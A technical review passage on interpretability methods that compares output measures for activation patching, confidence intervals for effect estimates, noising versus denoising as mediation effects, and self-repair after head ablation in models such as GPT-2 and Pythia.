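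With the reverse KL divergence, the recovery is only 17%, because the patched model still puts 87% of its probability on "Rome", which is very unlikely in the clean run. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives 24%. The flip rate is 0%, because the top token is still "Rome". If we treat the three logits as a hidden state, the recovery is 21% with Euclidean distance and 45% with cosine distance.

The measures diverge in a different way for stronger patches:

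| Logit of "Paris" after the patch | Logit difference | Probability | KL from the clean run | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 48% | Rome |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 84% | tie |
| 6 | 75% | 91% | 98% | Paris |

All three measures rank these patches in the same order, but only the logit difference grows in equal steps. This matters when researchers compare single patches with joint ones. Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit of "Paris" and together add 4, so their effects on the logit are additive. Measured by probability, each recovers 11% but the pair recovers 50%, so the components appear to reinforce each other. Measured by KL divergence, each recovers 48% and the pair 84%, so they appear partly redundant.

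The logit difference can also mislead, because it ignores every answer except the two it compares. Suppose that another patch produces the logits (0, 0, 4), and the model answers "other" with 96% probability. The logit difference is now 0, halfway between −4 and 4, so the recovery is 50%. Measured by probability or by KL divergence from the clean run, the recovery is 0%. However, KL divergence doesn't distinguish this patched run from the corrupted one, because both have a divergence of 3.788 from the clean run.

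### Why probability can miss harmful components

Some components lower the score of the right answer. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, these are the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and patched one head at a time, logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability detected only 10.7.

A probability cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Under Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation criterion, a harmful head was detected only if its effect was below −0.027, which required eliminating nearly all of that probability. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it was not detected.

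Probability is more likely to miss harmful heads when the corruption is stronger. Replacing all the names in the sentence with unrelated ones reduced the original answer's probability in the corrupted run to 0.0005. Logit difference still detected both negative name movers, but probability detected neither. Noise left the answer's probability at 0.13, which gave harmful heads more room to lower it. A researcher who uses probability should therefore first check how probable the original answer remains in the corrupted run.

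The measure also changed where the effects appeared in the prompt. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every token position, several layers at a time, and summed the effects over layers. With swapped subjects, the total at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference. Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that the model processes facts at the subject's last token appears much better supported when effects are measured by probability.

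Zhang and Nanda's main argument for logit difference is that it isolates the choice between two answers. A head might, for example, raise the logits of all names equally. Patching it can make "Mary" more probable relative to ordinary words, even though the head does nothing to distinguish "Mary" from "John". The head's contribution affects the probability and logit of "Mary", but it cancels in Logit(Mary) − Logit(John). This is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know why the model outputs a name at all, because logit difference would miss this head.

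Logit difference requires a rival answer, which added noise doesn't supply, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the matched prompt when they tested noise. They generally advise against using probability and recommend logit difference. They consider KL divergence reasonable because it covers the whole output distribution.

### When a small change in the logits is a large change in the prediction

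Measuring an effect as a distance assumes that a small change is unimportant. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tests this assumption at the last step of the model, where the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into logits.

Let δ(t) be the change in the logit of token t, let p be the prediction before the change and p′ the prediction after it. Xu's *logit distance* D is the squared length of δ after subtracting the average change over the vocabulary. The *prediction change* is K = KL(p ‖ p′). K is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term, and for small changes the second-order term dominates:

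K ≈ F = ½ Σ p(t) [δ(t) − δ̄]², where δ̄ = Σ p(t) δ(t)

F is the Fisher term, named after the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a distribution is to small changes in its parameters. It is half the variance of the logit changes, with the probabilities as weights. Writing both quantities as sums over pairs of tokens shows how they differ, where V is the size of the vocabulary:

D = (1/V) Σ [δ(t) − δ(s)]²

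2F = Σ p(t) p(s) [δ(t) − δ(s)]²

D counts all pairs of tokens equally, and almost all pairs consist of tokens that have no realistic chance of coming next. F counts a pair only to the extent that both tokens are probable.

Xu's example is "She poured the milk into the", with the probability split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to two improbable tokens gives the same D but an F close to zero. In Xu's example, F is close to the KL divergence when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, F is 0.00500 and the exact KL divergence is 0.00499. The approximation is inaccurate for changes as large as the one from the clean to the patched logits in the Paris example, where F is 0.34 but the KL divergence is 1.97.

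To find such disagreements in real models, Xu used the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which gives perpendicular directions in the hidden state, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu took the part of the final hidden state along the least amplified 5% of directions and replaced it with its average over other documents. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but in every model the KL divergence and the change in the loss on the actual next token were several times as large as those from the random changes.

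This happens because the model's two leading candidates differ along these directions far more than random pairs of tokens do. Xu tested this explanation in two ways. The first was to raise the softmax temperature, which spreads the probability over more tokens. The KL effect shrank until it fell below that of random changes. The second was to replace this part of one document's hidden state with the same part from another document, whose top token was the first document's runner-up. In almost every model, this shifted the odds towards the second document's top token more than random swaps of the same length did.

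Ranking changes to the final hidden state by how far they move the logits would therefore put these changes below random ones that matter less for the prediction. The two kinds of change have the same length, so they would be tied if ranked by Euclidean distance between the hidden states. Xu tested only the final hidden state, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. At earlier layers, the remaining computation may amplify or cancel a change, so distance could be a better or worse guide there.

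### Checks in which the measures agreed

Other 2026 studies compared measures and found little difference. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it refuse or comply with requests. To find the connections that transmit this effect, they treated the steered run as clean and the unsteered run as corrupted. They mainly used logit difference, but it covers only two tokens and steering shifts the whole distribution, so they repeated the search with a *directional KL divergence*:

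m = KL(P_corrupted ‖ P) − KL(P_clean ‖ P)

This value rises when the output moves away from the corrupted prediction and towards the clean one. Plain KL divergence from the corrupted run would also give a high score to a connection that moves the output away from both predictions. The two measures selected circuits that reproduced the steering effect about equally well in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

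A little algebra explains why the results should be close. Expanding the logarithms gives

m = constant + Σ [P_clean(t) − P_corrupted(t)] ℓ(t)

The weights sum to zero, so the softmax's normalising term cancels and directional KL is a weighted logit difference over the whole vocabulary. If each of the two original runs puts nearly all its probability on one token, directional KL reduces to the ordinary logit difference between those two tokens. In the Paris example the weights are 0.947, −0.947 and 0, so the recovery is again 25%. The two measures share a weakness, since both give a recovery of 50% for the patch that makes the model answer "other".

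In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an output measure with a hidden-state measure. They copied activations or weights of single components from instruction-tuned models into the corresponding base models. Instructions such as "write in capital letters" affect the whole response, so a single answer token is a poor test of whether the model is following them. For earlier components, the researchers measured how similar a hidden state was to a direction representing the instruction, which they obtained by averaging the difference between prompts with and without it. For later components, they compared the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions with the same kind of similarity at the final layer. The two measures gave qualitatively similar patterns of important components.

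These two studies compared which components are selected under each measure. The Paris example shows that measures can produce the same ranking but effect sizes that differ by a factor of four, so comparing selections doesn't show that the sizes are interchangeable.

Whether different measures agree can depend on the strength of the intervention. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) swapped hidden units between images in a handwritten-digit classifier and a simplified version of it, then measured how well the two networks' outputs matched. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, three measures gave statistically indistinguishable scores between 0.94 and 0.99. At 50%, the score was 0.674 for matching predictions and 0.578 for a capped KL divergence, and their intervals didn't overlap. The agreement at 20% and below is weak evidence that the measures are equivalent,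 because all three scores were close to their maximum.

### Averages over prompts

Researchers usually report an average effect over many prompts. An average recovery of 50% could mean that a patch restores half the logit difference on every prompt, or that it restores all of it on half the prompts and none of it on the rest. The two cases suggest different mechanisms. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel, giving an average of zero.

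An average can hide large differences between documents, as Xu's results show. On average, replacing the least amplified directions changed the prediction several times as much as random changes did, but it had the larger effect in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the additional loss. In those documents, the two leading candidates differed strongly along the replaced directions, so looking at individual documents also helped to explain the effect.

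Prompts with a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs can dominate an average of recoveries. Suppose a patch adds 1 to the logit difference on two prompts, one with a gap of 8 and the other with a gap of 0.5. The recoveries are 12.5% and 200%, which average to 106%. Dividing the total effect by the total gap instead gives 2/8.5, or about 24%.

The number of measurements can also overstate the amount of evidence. One of Cheng and colleagues' datasets contains 10,280 token positions from only 80 responses. Positions in the same response share a prompt and much of their context, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow. Resampling whole responses would avoid this.

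### Selecting components after seeing their effects

A typical study patches every head and reports the effects of those with the largest estimates. These estimates tend to be too high, because a head is more likely to be selected if error has raised its estimate. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, and that each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest estimate would still typically be about 0.05.

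Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations is based on the spread of effects across heads, so it doesn't account for the error from using a limited sample of prompts. A few very large effects also widen that spread, which can hide moderate ones.

The simplest remedy is to select heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. If both steps must use the same prompts, a *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidate heads. For 95% confidence overall across 144 heads, each head's interval must have an error probability of 0.05/144, or about 0.035%.

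### Confidence intervals and repeated checking

Asiaee treats an effect as the average of a score over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of prompts n in advance, draws them independently and uses a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the sample average. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average lies within

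± √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

For 500 prompts and α = 0.05, the confidence interval for a single effect is ±0.061, or ±0.093 with a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads. Narrowing the uncorrected interval to ±0.01 would take about 18,400 prompts.

Researchers often don't fix the number of prompts, n, in advance. They look at the result after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop when it seems clear. Each look is another chance to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect, so the intervals no longer have their stated 95% coverage. Asiaee proposes *anytime-valid* intervals, which keep their coverage however often researchers look and whenever they stop. One construction allows the interval computed after n prompts an error probability of 6α/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to α over all n, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is at most α. The intervals are wider as a result, at ±0.129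 instead of ±0.061 after 500 prompts.

A second construction uses a hypothetical gambler for each possible value m of the true average. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each score Y multiplies this capital by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore rule out any m for which the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. When the scores vary little, the capital soon reaches 20 for wrong values of m, so the interval shrinks much faster than Hoeffding's.

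Asiaee tested Hoeffding and betting intervals on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, restoring the clean activations of 3 to 13 heads in the corrupted run. After 2,000 prompts, the Hoeffding intervals were about ±0.070 and the betting intervals about ±0.005. The table shows how many prompts each method needed to establish a minimum recovery.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | At least 0.90, Hoeffding | At least 0.90, betting | At least 0.95, betting |
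|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | more than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | more than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

To compare two explanations, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same inputs and computing an interval for the difference between their scores, because the difference usually varies less than either score. In the digit classifier, the scores for two ways of simplifying the network differed by 0.033. The Hoeffding interval of ±0.067 was too wide to show which was better, but the betting interval of ±0.016 excluded zero.

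Researchers may also want to test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee's method allows this if they still draw some interventions from the original distribution and give less weight to the ones they oversample, so that the average still describes that distribution. Targeted sampling was more useful for finding failures than for confirming good scores. In one test, confirming a score of at least 0.90 took 131 samples with targeted sampling and 64 without it.

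Because scores must lie between 0 and 1, Asiaee sets any recovery below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. A harmful component then scores zero, so this measure would miss the negative name movers, just as probability can. Clipping also turns random variation around zero into a positive average. Asiaee notes that other anytime-valid methods can handle unbounded quantities such as raw logit differences, but they need further assumptions about how the scores vary.

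## What does one component's effect mean when other components respond?

The effect of patching a component depends on what the rest of the model does, so even a precise measurement can give the wrong idea of how much the component matters. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, name movers and S-inhibition heads both contribute to the answer on the clean prompt. But ablating a name mover changes little if later heads then supply the name "Mary" instead, and restoring an S-inhibition head in a corrupted run changes little if the corrupted prompt contains no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues brought to language models, has separate names for the quantities these two experiments measure.

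### Noising and denoising measure different quantities

Patching in both directions involves four runs. Below, the first subscript of Y indicates the prompt and the second indicates the source of the component's activation, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted.

| Run | Prompt | Component's activation | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y₁₁ |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | Y₁₀ |
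| Denoising | corrupted | clean | Y₀₁ |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y₀₀ |

The *total effect* of changing the prompt is TE = Y₁₁ − Y₀₀. Each direction of patching isolates a change in the component alone:

PIE = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀ (denoising)

NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ (noising)

*Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2020) applies the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) to alcohol and blood pressure, with body mass index as one of the intermediate variables. The PIE is how much a non-drinker's blood pressure would change if they had the body mass index they would have as a drinker. The NIE is the difference between a drinker's actual blood pressure and what it would be if they had the body mass index they would have without alcohol. If extra weight raises blood pressure more in people who drink, the NIE is larger than the PIE.

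Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the same gap separates noising from denoising in a transformer. Subtracting one effect from the other gives the *interaction effect*:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

Denoising therefore measures PIE, and noising measures PIE + INT. The interaction effect, INT, is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. The rest of the total effect is the *pure direct effect*, PDE = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, which comes from changing the prompt from corrupted to clean while the component keeps its corrupted value. The total effect is therefore TE = PIE + PDE + INT.

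The names vary between papers. The definitions above follow Tyler VanderWeele's convention, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt. Judea Pearl, who proposed the natural indirect effect in 2001, defined it with the input held at its baseline, so Pearl's NIE is the PIE here. Gao and colleagues note that VanderWeele's NIE is also called the total indirect effect. The indirect effects that Vig and colleagues measured with the nurse prompt are PIEs under the definitions above.

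### Two components that back each other up or need each other

Suppose a circuit has two components, A and B, which both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. If a researcher patches only A, the effect depends on how the model combines A and B.

| Output | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ | Noising (NIE) | Denoising (PIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
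| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, either component can produce the answer alone, so corrupting only A has no effect, and restoring only A recovers the answer. In the AND circuit, the model needs both components, so corrupting A removes the answer, and restoring A has no effect while B is still corrupted. The two circuits give the same outputs on the two original prompts, so only the patched runs distinguish them.

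A researcher who used only noising would conclude that A is irrelevant in the OR circuit, and one who used only denoising would conclude the same in the AND circuit. Noising and denoising agree when the contributions add, as in the last row. Heimersheim and Nanda had already traced the gap between the two measures to AND and OR structures. The interaction effect quantifies this gap, including in circuits that mix AND and OR.

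### How far the two measures disagree in real models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in both directions and compared the two rankings of heads.

| Task | Model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | the two names swap places | 0.919 |
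| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | one gendered word | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | the first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | three unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | three unrelated names, none repeated | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | the first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The rankings mostly agree when the two prompts are close in meaning. The gender-bias result shows that the number of changed words is only a rough measure of that closeness.

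Interaction arises because every component in a transformer has a bypass. The residual stream carries information from earlier layers past the component, and the other heads in the same layer add their own outputs. Let δ_A be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and let δ_B be the change in everything else in the stream at that point. Later layers read only the sum. If H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs, then

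INT = δ_Aᵀ H̄ δ_B

Suppose, for example, that the stream is a single number z, equal to 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output is z². On the clean prompt the component adds 2 and the bypass adds 3, so the output is 25. Denoising the component gives an effect of 2² − 0 = 4, and noising it gives an effect of 25 − 3² = 16. The difference is 12, which matches the formula because the second derivative of z² is 2 and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

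The formula implies that interaction is small if the prompts barely change the component or its bypass, or if the output depends almost linearly on the stream between the four runs. This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found noising and denoising nearly equal on pairs that differed in one pronoun. It also raises doubts about benchmarks that test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, where researchers know the right answer. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction of less than 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair they tested. A method could do well on these models and still fail where interactions are large.

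### The IOI heads under both measures

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the disagreement fits what the heads are reported to do. The effects below are changes in logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

| Head | Class | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
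| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.6 ranks as the second most helpful of the 144 heads when measured by denoising, but as the third most harmful when measured by noising. Its clean output strongly raises "Mary" in a run that has no other source of "Mary". Corrupting it in the clean run slightly improves the answer, because the rest of the model more than compensates.

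The heads that detect repetition show the opposite pattern. Denoising one of them alone does almost nothing, because its signal only helps if other heads are also processing a prompt with a repeated name. The 26 heads with the largest effects under noising include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, while the top 26 under denoising include only one of the nine, head 5.5. However, the four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank higher under denoising (between 4th and 12th) than under noising (between 15th and 128th).

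The sign of the interaction is informative, but it is not enough to identify what operation a head performs. Negative name mover 10.7 harms the answer and induction head 5.5 helps it, yet both have positive interactions. The denoising effect also varies widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the average effect for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit.

### Ablating several components at once

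Researchers often rank heads one at a time and then ablate a group. The effect of ablating two components together is

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the *cross-interaction*, the change in either component's effect once the other is already ablated. In the OR circuit, ablating A or B alone has no effect and ablating both has an effect of 1, so xINT is +1. In the AND circuit, each ablation alone has an effect of 1 and so do both together, so xINT is −1. These signs are the reverse of those of INT. Redundancy gives a negative INT, because a clean run already contains the alternative, and a positive xINT, because ablating the alternative makes the component matter more.

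A larger group has an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has 325 pairs and about 67 million such subsets, so single-head effects can't predict the group's effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts cannot explain the result. When the circuit is intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit is already ablated, ablating them raises it by 1.08, so then they push the model towards "John". The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 gives the joint effect of 3.68, apart from rounding.

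A cross-interaction can also reveal redundancy that an earlier study did not test for. In the greater-than task, ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the two. The original study had not ablated MLPs in combination.

Some of these terms would be impossible to estimate in medicine. Body mass index and a liver enzyme are both intermediate variables between alcohol and blood pressure, and body mass index also affects the enzyme. Gao and colleagues explain that separating all the routes would require the same person to have two values of body mass index at once. In a language model, path patching makes it possible to give one component two values at once.

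### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first sign that other components respond to an ablation came in 2022, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. The model still usually preferred the right name because backup name movers contributed more. Researchers call this *self-repair*. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured it again in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in those heads had been offsetting part of the ablation's effect.

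Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which switches off random units during training, had made the model robust to missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain self-repair in general. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its value from other prompts. For each layer, they compared the *direct effect*, the amount its output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed, with the actual change in that logit after the ablation.

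When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer, a response called the *Hydra effect*. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

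McGrath and colleagues illustrated the two responses with a toy model in which one component contributes x and a later one adds f. Under *erasure*, f = −x, so the later component always cancels the first one's contribution, and ablating the first removes both. Under *self-repair*, f is zero while the first component works normally, and replaces its contribution when it is ablated. Ablation leaves the final output unchanged in both cases, but only self-repair requires a component that becomes active in response. Later disagreements about self-repair are largely about which of these two mechanisms occurs in real models.

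### Rushing and Nanda's explanations

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of selected prompts. They ablated single heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of training text. They defined self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and ablation sometimes improved the prediction.

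One source of self-repair was LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the final matrix. It divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. If no other component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

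where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A change of 2% in the scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, without any component taking over its work. Across many layers, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values for individual tokens.

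They traced another part of the repair to individual neurons that perform erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes this response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But which neurons did the repair varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

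They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. More speculatively, they suggested that the residual stream holds a provisional answer and that many layers correct whatever is still wrong with it. A backup head would then copy "Mary" because no earlier head had done so. As evidence, backup heads in the intact model began copying names when they were given the stream that the name movers normally receive. But induction heads and previous token heads didn't seem to be repaired, so the idea would cover only some operations. The study also measured only direct effects on the next token, which leaves out heads that work by passing information to other heads.

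### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component already respond to it in the intact model. Ablation changes the signal they receive, and they keep responding to that signal in the same way.

To test this, they needed to weaken a signal gradually instead of removing it. They gave four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical, and asked for a verdict. In each model they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect of truth on the verdict. Let a and a′ be a core neuron's activations on a statement and its partner, let m be their midpoint, and let Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then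 gives a *dose* of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is +1 in the clean run, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when the neuron takes its value from the partner statement. At the midpoint, the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false.

Every ablation of the neuron gives some dose, but not always the one a researcher would expect. Suppose the activation is 12 on the true statement and 10 on the false one. Setting it to 11 gives a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero gives −11 for the true statement, far beyond a complete reversal, and +11 for the false one, which makes the signal for "false" much stronger than normal. Zero ablation would damage one verdict and support the other. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but a pair with a small Δ can receive a large dose.

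For each dose, Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution E of a later neuron or other direction, r:

1. Set the core to dose λ and record how strongly the model favours the correct verdict.
2. Also replace r's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core has the mirror-image dose.
3. E(λ) is the resulting drop in support for the correct verdict. It is negative if r had been opposing that verdict.

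They propose that, between doses of −1 and +1, this contribution follows a straight line, which they call the affine law:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, *own*, is r's contribution when the core carries no signal about truth, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ describes how r responds to the core. If γ is negative, r is a *counterweight*, whose contribution to the correct verdict rises as the core's signal weakens. If γ is positive, r is a *relay* that passes the signal on.

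One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B has an intercept of −1.78 on true statements and a slope of −1.16. Its predicted contribution is therefore −2.94 in the clean run (a dose of 1), −1.78 at a dose of 0 and −0.62 at a dose of −1. The neuron opposes the correct verdict at all three doses, but more weakly as the dose falls. In an ablation study, this weakening would count as compensation, even though the neuron responds to the core by the same rule at every dose.

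Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Predictions from lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in new measurements at −½ and +½, depending on the model. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the core's output direction matched the weights through which r reads the stream (pooled rank correlation of 0.73), which suggests that the coupling is part of the trained network and not something the intervention creates.

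The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so they are evidence that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared prediction error, with each error scaled by the measurement's uncertainty. But the curvature was small and hardly changed the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

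A more serious limitation is that the fits use averages over roughly 500 to 600 statement pairs per model. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each statement, the average could still be close to a straight line. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a threshold shared across statements than against abrupt switching within individual statements.

### The same heads in two studies

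Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on IOI in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These results can be compared with the cross-interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured by ablating all three name movers. If a head's contribution rises when the name movers lose their signal, its slope should be negative and its cross-interaction positive.

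| Head | Class | Slope γ | Change in noising effect once the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | backup name mover | −0.012 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | backup name mover | −0.004 | +0.02 |

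The slopes for 10.6 and 10.1 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two studies used different interventions but found the same three heads responding most, in the same order. Head 10.7 has by far the largest response. It normally lowers the logit of "Mary", so it has less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting that name. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 hardly respond in either study, although Wang and colleagues classed them as backups. Wang and colleagues used an arbitrary threshold to select the eight backups, and found that only four of them behaved like name movers.

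### Do backups switch on, or were they already responding?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that an ablation activates, which seems to contradict the dose account. To find backups, they measured the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and again with them ablated, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. They prove that this growth reflects all the interactions between a head and the ablated group, so there is no need to test millions of subsets. The method ranked a random documented backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

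These results are compatible with a head's contribution changing linearly with the dose. If own = −γ and γ is negative, a head contributes nothing in the clean run, where λ is +1, and contributes more as the dose falls. Such a head would look dormant and then active even though its response is linear, and measurements at two points can't distinguish this from a threshold. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers, which fits a graded response at least as well as a sudden one.

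The studies disagree more clearly about whether one mechanism is enough to explain repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided the repair on IOI into three parts: weaker suppression by heads such as 10.7, a net increase in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and the change in the final normalisation. When they zeroed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied only 0.32 of this, about a third, and other components supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. This doesn't refute the affine law, because a component can support the answer in the clean run and still have a negative slope. But Gupta and colleagues did not vary the dose, so nobody knows whether the 0.51 changes linearly with it.

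They also found that repair depends on model size. They ablated enough heads in six Pythia models to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their clean outputs. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss when all components respond | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with backup and suppression heads held fixed |
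|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

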